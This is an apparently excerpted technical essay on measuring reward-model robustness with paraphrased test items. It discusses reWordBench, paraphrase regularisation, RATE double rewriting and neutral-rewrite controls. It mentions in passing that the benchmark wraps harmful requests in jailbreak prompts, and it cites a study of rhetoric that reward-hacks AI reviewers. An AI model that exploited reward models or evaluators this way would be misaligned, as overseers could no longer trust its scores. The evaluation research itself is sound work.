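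A one-sided test for degradation, like that of Zang and colleagues, gives the same result when confidence rises as when it doesn't change. They intend this, since they are looking for vulnerabilities. The result is less reassuring when a language model has rewritten the chosen responses, because the rise may be the generator's gain outweighing a real loss. A two-sided test would flag the rise without identifying its cause. If the gain exactly offsets the loss, the reward, the margin and the ranking all stay the same, so none of these measures can detect the loss.

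## Choosing a generator and writing its instruction

Testers who can't separate the generator's gain from the finished scores can still try to keep it small by choosing a generator whose habits have little effect on the reward and telling it what to leave unchanged. reWordBench is a useful case because Wu and colleagues applied several kinds of generator to the same benchmark and published the instruction they gave to the aligned one.

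### Twenty-eight ways to change a test item

The benchmark takes items from RewardBench and changes them in 28 ways. Nine are general templates, such as adding quotation marks, appending a web link or encoding the prompt in a cipher. Nine more each target one subject. They shorten Python code or add misleading comments to it, change the format of mathematical answers, or wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training.

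The other ten imitate noise that might appear in a reward model's inputs in real use, and they come from different kinds of generators. Scripts introduce typos, delete a word or replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. OPUS-MT, a set of small translation models, translates the English into Spanish and back five times. A speech synthesiser reads the text aloud and a speech recogniser transcribes the audio. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an aligned model that Meta released in 2024, paraphrases the prompt and both responses.

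Wu and colleagues list the change in ranking accuracy for each of ten public reward models. Averaging over the ten gives a rough comparison of the generators:

| Generator | Mean drop in accuracy (points) | Range over ten reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct, paraphrase | 12.1 | 7.9 to 15.6 |
| OPUS-MT, to Spanish and back | 14.0 | 5.2 to 20.7 |
| Speech synthesis and recognition | 11.9 | 3.1 to 19.2 |
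| Script, neighbouring letters swapped | 6.8 | −4.8 to 17.2 |
| Script, one word deleted | 1.9 | −0.7 to 4.4 |
| Script, lookalike letters | 30.4 | 19.8 to 39.0 |

The first three averages are close, but the generators make different mistakes. In the ocean-animals item, OPUS-MT left the chosen response unchanged and turned the rejected one into "Common incidences of sharks, whales and dolphins from the ocean." That garbled sentence should score lower, which widens the margin. Llama made the rejected response longer and more fluent, which probably narrows the margin. Translation also changed the prompt from "Name two animal species" to "It names two animal species", which is no longer a request.

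For rewrites made by translation, speech or word deletion, Wu and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the original and the rewrite (identical texts score 1), using vectors from an older language model, the Universal Sentence Encoder. If a rewrite fell short, they tried again, up to ten times. They did not apply this threshold to Llama's paraphrases, relying instead on the instruction and on looking through examples by hand. A similarity threshold is better suited to catching garbled text than polished text anyway.

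### Why paraphrasing hurt most on safety

Llama's instruction is to paraphrase "while maintaining the style", keep the meaning "completely" the same, and add no extra text. Any addition, such as an opening line announcing the paraphrase, would end up in the scored response. The instruction doesn't mention spelling mistakes, length, layout or politeness, which could all count as style, so Llama has to infer whether to preserve them.

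Wu and colleagues trained a reward model in the ordinary way on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations, and measured how many points of accuracy it lost in each subject.

| RewardBench category | Drop under paraphrase | Drop under the other transformations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat Hard | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Safety | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 21.9 |

(The Reasoning figure for paraphrase is hard to interpret. The category consists of mathematics and code, and the paper's appendix lists both as exempt from paraphrasing.)

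Safety is the only category in which paraphrasing did more damage than the other transformations. This may be because Llama softened the harmful responses. In most safety items, the harmful response is the rejected one and is paired with a refusal, so softening it would narrow the margin. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A different aligned model does soften offensive text when asked only to paraphrase it. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini 23,347 sentences containing slurs and other sensitive expressions to paraphrase. Ten native speakers with a background in linguistics then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale from formal to taboo, without knowing which was which. On average, the paraphrases were rated 0.87 levels lower than the originals for sentences rated derogatory, and 1.7 levels lower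 for those rated taboo. Noisy ratings would produce some drop, since a sentence at the top of the scale can only move down, but 1.7 levels out of a possible 3 is a large drop. The model refused outright only 232 times in 70,041 attempts, so a tester who checked only for refusals would have missed nearly all of the softening.

That result makes the hypothesis plausible for Llama but doesn't establish it, because the models differ and Wu and colleagues told theirs to keep the style. There are also other explanations. A reward model may recognise a stock refusal like "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" by its wording, which a paraphrase would change. Or the paraphrased prompt may have sounded less dangerous, which makes refusing look like a worse answer.

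Raw rewards would help to tell whether a rewrite softened the rejected response, which should raise its reward, or broke a stock phrase in the chosen one, which should lower its reward. Wu and colleagues plot both rewards before and after each transformation, but they discuss the direction of change only for swapped answer formats in mathematics, where the chosen response lost reward and the rejected one gained it.

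### Comparing the kinds of generator

No generator is best on every count. The last column of this table is mostly inference, because studies rarely measure generator bias directly.

| Generator | Fidelity to the request | Realism | Cost | Likely bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templates and rules | Very high, since every edit is known | Low, except for simple deletions | Almost none | Little beyond the scripted edit |
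| Character noise | High while the text stays readable | Fair for prompts, low for responses | Almost none | Downward, from added errors |
| Translation models | Uneven | Fair | Low | Downward, from awkward wording |
| Base models without alignment training | Poor until adapted | High | Moderate, with some training | Less from reward training, but model-family effects remain |
| Small paraphrasers | Uneven | Fair | Low | Depends on their training |
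| Large aligned models | Good, with unrequested changes | High | Moderate | Often upward |
| Human writers | Good | Very high | High | Probably small and varied |

Rules can remove behaviours as well as add clutter. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) describes rules that each remove one behaviour from a response, such as formatting, a concluding summary or a disclaimer, and keep the remaining text word for word. A tester can use such a rule to measure how much a disclaimer affects the reward. The rules still needed checking. Of the sentences that the disclaimer rule removed, 87% were disclaimers, and all 20 checked matches for a rule meant to find remarks aimed at the grader were legitimate text. The summary rule, however, deleted no answer line in 10,907 rewrites. A tester can also find and repair a faulty rule more easily than a language model's tendency.

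Using a base model as the generator avoids the reward training that causes much of the problem. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall, and *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports that detectors rate text from base models as more human than text from their instruction-tuned versions. But a base model continues a text instead of following an instruction, so it needs at least light training before it can paraphrase, and the examples used for that training can introduce new stylistic patterns. Human-like style also does not guarantee an unchanged reward, because rewriting a rough draft in ordinary human prose may still remove its errors.

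Small paraphrasers save money, but many of them are aligned models too. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) used two instruction-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters, which fit on a single graphics card, but needed a cleaning step to remove formatting artefacts. Small models aren't necessarily more neutral in style. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trained small models to rewrite AI-edited paragraphs in a particular user's style, then had language models rate how machine-like the human, AI-edited and rewritten paragraphs were from 0 to 10. Human paragraphs averaged 3.5, the AI-edited inputs 6.9 and the rewrites 5.3. Rewriters with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters produced more machine-like text than one with 7 billion.

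Human rewrites remain the natural reference for judging a generator's rewrites, and even a few dozen would give a tester something to compare. In the essay comparison described earlier, people's own revisions were small and went in many directions, so their effects on the reward are more likely to average out. Writers hired online would have to do the work without a language model, which may be hard to enforce.

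### What happens when the generator or instruction changes

Repeating a test with a different generator is a simple check on generator bias. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, a study of multiple-choice tests. A language model's answer on such a test is usually the option it assigns the highest probability, so it can choose a wrong option because the wording is familiar. Janeiro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write five paraphrases of every option and scored each option by its most probable version. This shrank the gap between models that had learned the same facts from differently worded text. Paraphrases by GPT and Gemini shrank it in the same way.

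That agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one company's model, but it can't rule out a habit that all three share, since all three are aligned models. Replacing one of them with something unlike it, such as a translation model or a person, would be more informative. If two generators this different give the same result, a shared habit is a less likely explanation. If they disagree, at least one of them affects the result, though the disagreement doesn't show which one.

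In the same study, replacing only the correct answers on a science test with their most probable paraphrases raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 8 points, and paraphrasing only the wrong answers lowered it by about 12. These figures are based on probabilities, not rewards, and choosing the most probable paraphrase inflates them, but they are still a good reason to treat both responses the same way.

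Scoring the same rewrites with different reward models can show whether damaged meaning caused a reward model's errors on them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which calculate a reward from the probabilities of two language models. Both kinds learned to score handwritten statements of agreement above statements of disagreement. On paraphrases of those statements, the ordinary models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. Because the ordinary models ranked the paraphrases correctly, the paraphrases must have kept the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, so damaged meaning didn't cause the implicit models' errors. This kind of comparison doesn't rule out generator bias, because the same habit of the generator can affect two reward models' scores differently.

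Changing the instruction seems to help less than one might hope. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, three aligned models revised 86 student essays under five instructions. They changed the meaning substantially even when told to make minimal edits or to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The models also received an expert's feedback on each essay, which may have encouraged them to go beyond grammar, so a plain paraphrase instruction might change the meaning less.

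*Say It Another Way* (2025) compares controlled paraphrases, which make a specified type of change, with uncontrolled ones. Gemma3-12B, the most accurate of the nine models tested, scored 56.7% on a general-knowledge test with the original questions, 55.5% with controlled paraphrases and 54.3% with uncontrolled ones. The drop was twice as large with the unrestricted instruction, though both drops were small. Most of the other models scored close to chance on this test and showed no consistent pattern.

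### Writing the instruction

Words like "improve", "polish" and "clarify" instruct the generator to make the text better, which a tester wants to avoid. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) used such instructions to study how ordinary writing help changes a text, and they are reasonable for that purpose. Of the ten examples it lists, only "Rephrase the following text" requests nothing beyond new wording. Even that is too open for a reward-model test, because it doesn't specify what has to stay the same.

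An instruction can name the properties that the rewrite must preserve. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how language models label rude comments, told Claude Sonnet to keep each comment's "level of politeness or rudeness exactly as they are". It used two requests that were identical except that one told Sonnet to keep addressing the other person as "you" and the other told it to switch to "they". Both versions of a comment therefore came from the same generator, and any tendency that affected both equally would cancel out when the researchers compared them. A neutral rewrite from the same generator can serve as the comparison text in the same way.

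For a paraphrase test of a reward model, an instruction along these lines would cover the gaps in the one from reWordBench:

> Rewrite the text below in different words. Do not improve it. Keep its meaning, tone, layout and approximate length, and about as many spelling and grammar mistakes as it has now. If it is rude, harmful or wrong, leave it equally so. Output only the rewritten text.

Nobody has tested this suggested wording. The request about mistakes may be hard to follow because paraphrasing can remove a misspelled word, and an aligned model may refuse the sentence about harmful text or ignore it without saying so. A tester should try several wordings on a small sample and count errors, words and list items before and after rewriting.

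The best instruction may also depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes a behaviour. He and colleagues had two language models rate the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. Rewrites from a simple request to add a behaviour scored about 9.4, nearly as high as those from the researchers' own guided procedure. For removing a behaviour, the simple request scored 8.0 and 8.4, against 9.3 and 9.2 for the guided procedure. Random edits scored far lower in both cases. The judges were aligned models themselves and may have given higher ratings for the same polish that inflates the reward, so high ratings don't show that the rewrites were free of generator bias.

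A generator told to make one change can still make others. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) examines rewrites with one planted change of meaning, such as turning "often" into "always". A review of 24 source texts and their rewrites found that the information asserted had changed in some other way in 20 cases. In one, the generator made an approximate ratio exact, as requested, but also made a tentative inference about astronomy definite. The count is rough because a single reviewer made these judgements.

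Such changes are easy to miss in fluent text. In one case from the same study, the language model DeepSeek rejected the switch from "often" to "always" when it was the only edit, but approved it as minor when it was part of a broader rewrite. When given a checklist, DeepSeek rejected the broader rewrite too, identifying both the switch and a change in the scope of the last claim. Human annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) also had trouble. They agreed that rewriting seldom changed a claim's meaning, but disagreed about which claims it had changed.

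### Training a reward model on paraphrases

Wu and colleagues also used Llama's paraphrases to make a reward model more robust. HelpSteer2 gives each response y a human score s. They had Llama paraphrase the response, which gives ỹ, and trained the reward model r to minimise the average of

( r(x, y) − s )² + α · ( r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ) )²

The first term keeps the reward close to the human score. The second, weighted by α, penalises any difference between the rewards of the original and the paraphrase. They set α to 10. For comparison, they trained another reward model on the paraphrases as extra data, giving each the same human score as its original.

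| Category | Accuracy on original items, standard → regularised | Drop under paraphrase | Drop under all transformations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 6.6 → 6.4 | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 4.9 → 5.5 | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The total drop shrank in every category, even though most of the transformations look nothing like a paraphrase. The regularised model started from a lower accuracy, so a smaller drop does not always mean higher accuracy after the change. Subtracting the paraphrase drop from each model's Chat Hard accuracy leaves about 64% for the standard model and 60% for the regularised one. On transformed items, the regularised model was less accurate than the standard one in Safety (73.1% against 75.3%) but more accurate in the other three categories.

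They then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers from a language model. Language-model judges preferred the regularised model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons. One judge was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which also wrote the paraphrases, so its biases could have affected both the paraphrases and the judgements, in the regularised model's favour. To control for length, Wu and colleagues also compared only answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens (words or word fragments). In the three settings, Llama still preferred the regularised model's answers in 58%, 57% and 52% of cases, but a second judge, Qwen2.5-72B, did so in 50%, 54% and 47%. With only 100 to 250 pairs per setting, Qwen's results are indistinguishable from a tie.

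The penalty assumes that a paraphrase deserves the same reward as its original. If the generator really improves the text, the reward model learns to ignore the improvement. Suppose the human score depends only on tidiness, with a weight of 1, and that tidiness has a variance of 1 across the training responses. If each paraphrase is tidier by d, a reward model that gives tidiness a weight of w has an average loss of (w − 1)² + α·w²·d², which is smallest at

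w = 1 / (1 + α·d²)

With α = 10 and paraphrases that are tidier by half a standard deviation, w is 0.29, so the reward model gives tidiness less than a third of the weight it should. If the paraphrases are tidier by only a tenth of a standard deviation, w is 0.91. Using the paraphrases as extra data does much less harm, and w stays at about 0.9 even with the larger shift. A real reward model depends on many features, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

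This would explain the lower accuracy on original items, but there is another possible explanation. Some RewardBench items contain accidental clues, such as the answer format in mathematics, and a reward model that stops using them will also lose accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not check whether their regularised model still rewards real improvements. A direct check would test whether the model still scores the better response higher when the two responses differ only by a correction that people value.

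A developer could also change the penalty to compare two paraphrases of the same response by the same generator, rather than the original with its paraphrase. Both paraphrases would tend to share the generator's improvements, so d would be close to zero, and the penalty would do less to train the reward model to ignore real quality. However, the training comparisons would also vary less in wording, which might make the reward model less robust.

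## Measuring and cancelling the bias by rewriting twice

Two rewrites by the same generator tend to share the traits it adds, so comparing them with each other, instead of with the original text, can cancel much of the generator bias. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a method by Reber and colleagues, uses this idea. The generator rewrites each text to flip an attribute such as sentiment, then rewrites the result to flip the attribute back, and the tester compares the rewards of the two rewrites. A plain paraphrase test doesn't flip an attribute, so it needs a different control.

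### Three estimates of one effect

The quantity of interest is how much an attribute changes the reward when everything else about the text stays the same. Reber and colleagues call it the average treatment effect:

effect = average of [ r(x, y with the attribute) − r(x, y without it) ]

The two versions of y are otherwise identical. A tester can average the difference in reward between them over all texts, only over those that have the attribute, or only over those that lack it. These averages can differ, because making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower the reward more than making an unhelpful answer helpful raises it.

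A dataset contains only one version of each text. The naive estimate ignores this problem and subtracts the average reward of the texts without the attribute from the average reward of those with it, so any other difference between the two groups ends up in the result. The other two estimates use rewrites:

| Estimate | Text that has the attribute | Text that lacks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single rewrite | r(original) − r(first rewrite) | r(first rewrite) − r(original) |
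| Double rewriting | r(second rewrite) − r(first rewrite) | r(first rewrite) − r(second rewrite) |

The version with the attribute always comes first in the subtraction. The tester averages the results within each group of texts and weights the two averages by group size.

Reber and colleagues include two film reviews that show the difference. The attribute is whether the review starts with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. The generator is GPT-4o.

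| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starts with a vowel, full of typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The first review begins "It wsa great to see smoe". GPT-4o dropped the opening "It" to make the text start with a consonant, and also corrected every typo. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points. The second rewrite put "It was" back and kept the correct spelling, so it scored the same as the first, and the double-rewrite estimate is zero. Averaged over both reviews, the single-rewrite effect is −1.0 and the double-rewrite effect is −0.05. The naive estimate is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.

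In the other review, a change of meaning cancels in the same way. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" to start with a vowel, then wrote "My ex-girlfriend" when rewriting it back. Both rewrites contain "ex-girlfriend", so this change has little influence on the comparison between them.

### Measuring the bias from the round trip

The second rewrite and the original are supposed to have the same attribute, so any difference in their rewards is a sign that rewriting changed something else:

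round-trip shift = r(second rewrite) − r(original)

The shift is +2.0 for the review with typos and +0.1 for the clean one. The single and double estimates differ by exactly this amount, with a sign that depends on whether the original had the attribute.

Reber and colleagues used this check on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of chatbot responses. They plotted the ArmoRM reward model's rewards for the original responses and for the same responses after two sentiment rewrites, and the two distributions differed. They don't state in the text which way the rewards moved, but in the ten examples in their appendix, the rewards fall by 0.006 on average. Most of the responses score between 0.05 and 0.11.

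One response accounts for most of that fall, and generator bias is probably not the reason. The original recommends bouillabaisse as "one great example" of a seafood soup, but the dataset's labels mark it as lacking positive sentiment. GPT-4o first changed the phrase to "a wonderful example" and then, when told to reverse the sentiment, to "a disappointing example". The reward fell from 0.100 for the original to 0.051 for the second rewrite because the text had become negative. A round-trip shift is therefore a reason to check the texts, and it measures generator bias only if the attribute returned to where it started. Reber and colleagues noticed such cases. For example, one rewrite turned a neutral question about folding clothes into one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". They left HH-RLHF out of their main comparison of reward models.

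### Why the errors should cancel

The argument behind double rewriting divides a text into three parts. W is the attribute under test, Z is everything a rewrite never changes (such as the topic), and ξ is everything it might change without being asked (such as spelling). Reber and colleagues then make two assumptions:

1. After any rewrite, ξ is a random draw from the same distribution, whichever way the rewrite changed W.
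2. The reward is a sum of two separate terms, r = a(W, Z) + b(ξ), so unrequested changes are worth the same whether or not the text has the attribute. (Both terms may also depend on the prompt.)

Let B be the average of b(ξ) over the generator's rewrites. For a text that has the attribute, the first rewrite has an expected reward of a(0, Z) + B, and the second has a(1, Z) + B. Subtracting gives

a(1, Z) + B − a(0, Z) − B = a(1, Z) − a(0, Z)

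which is the true effect. The same steps work for a text that lacks the attribute. B can be large, and the tester never needs to know what it consists of.

The assumptions are sufficient for the method to work, but Reber and colleagues present their proof only as evidence that it works in some situations. Under the first assumption, ξ doesn't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and both rewrites draw it from the same distribution. This implies that a second rewrite leaves the text no more polished than the first did.

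### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they already knew the effect. In their typo experiment, they took IMDB film reviews and scrambled words only in those that started with a vowel, varying the share of words scrambled. FsfairX then scored the reviews. The true effect of the first letter should be near zero however many typos there are. The naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further below zero as the typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

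The paper shows these results only as a graph, but its appendix lists ArmoRM rewards for ten of the reviews. Three of these reviews originally started with a vowel. For those three, the average single-rewrite effect is −0.021 and the average double-rewrite effect is 0.0001.

GPT-4o failed to make the requested change in two of the three. Their first rewrites open with "In the title" and "Until the last 20 minutes", which still start with vowels. These failures are harmless when the attribute has no effect. If the attribute had an effect, every failed rewrite would pull the estimate towards zero, and double rewriting can't correct for that.

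In another review in the appendix, GPT-4o corrected only the first sentence and left the rest as it was, including "aMny ealry reviewers". The second rewrite left the same typos. The reward was 0.052 for the original and 0.062 for both rewrites, so the partial correction cancelled as well as a complete one would have.

A second experiment replaced the reward model with DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier. Its output should depend on how positive a review is, not on its length, so the effect of length should be about zero. Reber and colleagues selected reviews to make datasets with an increasingly strong link between length and sentiment, from no link to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. Each dataset had the same number of reviews, 9,374 according to the paper's text, though the counts in its appendix add up to about 9,148. The naive estimate rose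 strongly as the link strengthened. The single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates both stayed near zero, though only the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards.

They also ran a version with ArmoRM and 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's rewards, but it shouldn't change when a tester selects responses in which helpfulness and complexity are correlated. The naive estimate changed a lot, while the estimates from the two rewriting methods changed little, and double rewriting's changed least.

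Correcting typos is an ideal case for the method because GPT-4o does it regardless of the direction in which it changes the attribute. None of the three experiments deliberately includes an error that occurs in only one direction.

### What happens to length bias

Using RATE, the double-rewrite method, Reber and colleagues found that length, complexity and helpfulness had much smaller effects on the scores of several leading reward models than the naive method had estimated, and that sentiment had larger effects. They also found that OffsetBias reduced the preference for length seen in FsfairX by less than it first appeared, and that OffsetBias's extra training may have taught it to penalise complexity.

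Most of this comparison is between double rewriting and no rewriting, so it gives little evidence of how much the second rewrite contributed to the correction. The appendix gives a hint with eight answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from an online forum, and ArmoRM's rewards for them. Across these examples, the average effect of length is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewriting.

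Another example, an explanation of why people shake their limbs after stretching, shows how this can happen. The original scored 0.113, the longer version 0.127 and the shortened second rewrite 0.138. Length adds 0.013 to the score by the single-rewrite estimate but subtracts 0.011 by the double-rewrite estimate. GPT-4o's tidying apparently affected the score more than the extra words did.

Eight answers are far too few to establish the size of the effect. The four that were originally short gained an average of 0.025 over the round trip, and the four that were originally long lost 0.009. A likely reason for the loss is that shortening removes content that the generator can't recover when it lengthens the text again.

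### When the second rewrite adds a further gain

Suppose the first rewrite gains g from the generator's habits and the second gains a further u on top of that. If the true effect is τ and a share p of the texts has the attribute, the estimates become:

| Estimate | Text that has the attribute | Text that lacks it | All texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single rewrite | τ − g | τ + g | τ + (1 − 2p)·g |
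| Double rewriting | τ + u | τ − u | τ + (2p − 1)·u |

A balanced sample (p = 0.5) removes both errors, but only if the two groups gain equally. In the typo experiment, only the reviews starting with a vowel had scrambled words to correct, so a balanced sample would not have fixed the single-rewrite estimate.

Double rewriting is the better method as long as u is smaller than g, and there are good reasons to expect that. Suppose a text has ten typos that each lower the reward by 0.1, and the generator corrects 80% of the typos in any text it rewrites. The first rewrite raises the reward by 0.8. Two typos remain, so the second rewrite raises it by only 0.16 on average, and the error shrinks to a fifth. If the generator corrected every typo in the first rewrite, there would be no error.

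Generators seem to change a text less on a second pass. *ARB* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of machine-written text, includes human texts rewritten by a language model and machine-written texts that the same model then rewrote. The edit distance between a text and its rewrite, which is 0 if they are identical, was 0.60 for the human texts and 0.35 for the machine-written ones. The second figure is still substantial, so a tester shouldn't assume that u is zero.

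Repeated rewriting can also keep raising a score. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite research papers up to three times and had other language models review every version. When Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting and the reviewers used a standard prompt, the average rating was 0.29 points above the original's after one rewrite and 0.41 above it after two, so the second rewrite added about 40% as much as the first. The third added little. The models were asked to strengthen the rhetoric each time, so the gains were at least partly requested, and the scores were reviewers' ratings rather than rewards.

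A third rewrite would let a tester measure the build-up. The first and third rewrites have the same attribute, so any difference between their rewards comes from the two extra rewrites. Comparing the second rewrite with the average of the other two would also cancel a gain that grows by the same amount with each rewrite. In the example with ten typos, this would reduce the error from 0.16 to about 0.06. Nobody seems to have tried this. The cost would be modest, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice each.

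### When the error depends on the direction

An aligned model may make a hostile text fully friendly but make a friendly text only mildly hostile. If real hostility lowers the reward by 3 points, for example, the model's mildly hostile rewrites might lower it by only 2.

Rewriting twice turns a hostile original friendly and then mildly hostile, and a friendly original mildly hostile and then friendly. Double rewriting therefore compares a mildly hostile text with a friendly one in both cases and gives −2 instead of −3. Balancing the sample doesn't help because both groups have the same error. The single-rewrite estimate for hostile originals does better here because it uses the hostile original itself, and it gives −3 − g.

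The tester can reveal the problem by reporting the round-trip shift separately for each group. In this example, the hostile originals gain one point more over the round trip than the friendly ones. But hostile texts may also contain more typos, which would produce a similar pattern, so someone still has to check whether the second rewrites are as hostile as the originals.

The generator can also overshoot the original's sentiment. Reber and colleagues give the example of a review that praises a film's craft, calls its plot a jumble, and recommends it to people interested in India. After two rewrites, the film has "outstanding performances" and a plot that is a "masterful blend of narratives". The reward barely changed (from 0.1127 to 0.1131), but the test now compares rave reviews with bad ones, even though the original was mixed.

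Lost content is a more serious problem for attributes like helpfulness. One original answer lists five hit songs with their artists and chart positions. GPT-4o was told to make it unhelpful and wrote "Here are some songs from the 2000s." When told to make that sentence helpful, it added only a friendly opening, because the songs were no longer in the text. The reward was 0.102 for the original, 0.059 for the first rewrite and 0.068 for the second. The single-rewrite estimate for helpfulness is therefore 0.043, and the double-rewrite estimate is 0.009, which is roughly the reward added by the friendly opening.

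The same thing happened in other examples. GPT-4o reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking." When told to make this helpful, it asked for more details, as if the sentence were a message from a user. Across the seven helpful HelpSteer responses in the appendix's table, the average effect of helpfulness is 0.038 with single rewrites and about zero with double rewriting. It is hard to believe that ArmoRM's scores are unaffected by whether an answer contains any information. Part of the gap between the naive and double-rewrite estimates for helpfulness may therefore come from lost content rather than from a better correction.

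For such attributes, a tester has reason to prefer the estimate from texts that lack the attribute. The generator first adds material to these texts and then removes it, so the original content is more likely to survive.

### When unrequested changes interact with the attribute

The other assumption fails if polish raises the reward more in some texts than in others. Suppose positive sentiment adds 1 point to a sloppy review and 1.5 points to a well-edited one. Both rewrites are well edited, so double rewriting gives an estimate of 1.5 instead of 1, even if every original was sloppy.

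That figure is correct for polished texts, which may matter more than hastily typed reviews to a developer who will use the reward model to score an aligned model's answers. It is the wrong figure for a tester who wants to know how the reward model treats human writing, and more rewriting would not fix that.

Reber and colleagues suggest repeating their typo experiment with a particular generator and reward model to find out whether errors cancel for that pair. The tester plants a known flaw in the texts that have the attribute, varies how common the flaw is, and checks whether the estimate changes. If it doesn't, errors connected with that flaw cancel, but the generator may still express the attribute better in one direction than in the other.

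### How a later study used the method

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues started every item from an answer by GPT-4o. They compared a rewrite that exaggerated a feature of the answer with a second rewrite in which GPT-4o undid the exaggeration.

All the items run in the same direction, so a further gain from the second rewrite would not cancel. Each comparison measures τ − u, so a positive u would make the reward models' preference for the feature look weaker than it is. The error is probably small. The starting texts already came from GPT-4o, so there was less to improve. Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted only which version scored higher, so a small shift matters only in close comparisons.

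The instructions are a bigger concern because those for the two rewrites did not always match. For length, GPT-4o had to make the answer longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else". For vagueness, the first rewrite had to give a broad overview of many aspects, and the second had to cover the single most relevant one in depth. The two versions therefore differ in how many aspects they cover as well as in vagueness.

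The published instruction for undoing structure is to remove agreeable language, which is identical to the instruction for undoing sycophancy, another of the study's five features. This is probably a copying error in the appendix. If GPT-4o really received this instruction, many of the answers meant to lack exaggerated structure would have kept their lists, and the 89.5% preference for structured answers would need another explanation.

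Bharadwaj and colleagues report no comparison with single rewrites, so their figures don't show how much the second rewrite changed. They also used single rewrites in the training data for correcting the reward models. In each training pair, the worse response is a GPT-4o rewrite that shows the feature, and the better response is an original. A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to penalize GPT-4o's rewriting style as well as the feature. The later tests would not detect this, because both versions in each test pair came from GPT-4o.

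### Neutral rewrites as a control

In a robustness test, the control is a neutral rewrite, which the same generator makes from the same original with an instruction to change nothing that matters. Two subtractions then separate the generator's contribution from the reaction to the change:

generator bias ≈ average of [ r(neutral rewrite) − r(original) ]

effect of the change ≈ average of [ r(test rewrite) − r(neutral rewrite) ]

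Suppose a tester wants to know whether unusual vocabulary lowers a response's reward. The original scores 2.0, the version with unusual words scores 1.9, and a neutral rewrite scores 2.6. The generator's habits therefore raised the reward by 0.6, and the unusual vocabulary lowered it by 0.7. Comparing only the first two scores would make the reward model look robust. When the tester rewrites both responses in a pair, the same calculation applies to the difference between their rewards.

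The neutral rewrite has to involve about as much rewriting as the test rewrite. A generator told to change nothing may return the text unchanged. GPT-4o seems to have done this with a story about Jesus at a well in the HelpSteer sample, where the original and both rewrites have the same reward to five decimal places. An exact copy contains none of the generator's habits, so it can't control for them.

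An instruction to reword freely avoids that problem but creates another when the test itself measures the effect of paraphrasing. The neutral rewrite is then just another paraphrase, so subtracting its reward removes the effect of rewording along with the generator bias. A tester can still compare two paraphrases by the same generator and count how often the reward model ranks the pair of responses differently. This shows how sensitive the model is to wording, but not whether paraphrasing in general raises or lowers the reward. Measuring that requires a paraphrase from another source, such as a person.

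Research on other kinds of models has used similar controls. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) examines systems in which one language model rewrites retrieved documents and another answers questions from them. To test how much the results depend on the correct answer appearing in the rewritten text, the experiment hides the answer behind a marker in one version and hides a different passage in a placebo version. Both versions contain the marker, so subtracting the placebo's effect removes the disturbance the marker causes.

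Li and colleagues used two opposite rewrites of each paper instead of a neutral one. In one, the generator put the contributions in the foreground, and in the other it worked them into the narrative. Averaged over generators, reviewers and prompts, ratings rose by 0.19 for the first version and 0.05 for the second. The difference of 0.14 is due to the direction of the rewrite. If the two instructions had equal and opposite effects, the average of the two increases, 0.12, would be the gain from rewriting itself.

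This design could also replace RATE's chain of two rewrites, with the generator producing both versions directly from the original. Each version goes through one rewrite, so no gain builds up and the loss of content in one version can't affect the other. But a generator told to make a positive review positive may barely change it, or may exaggerate how positive it is.

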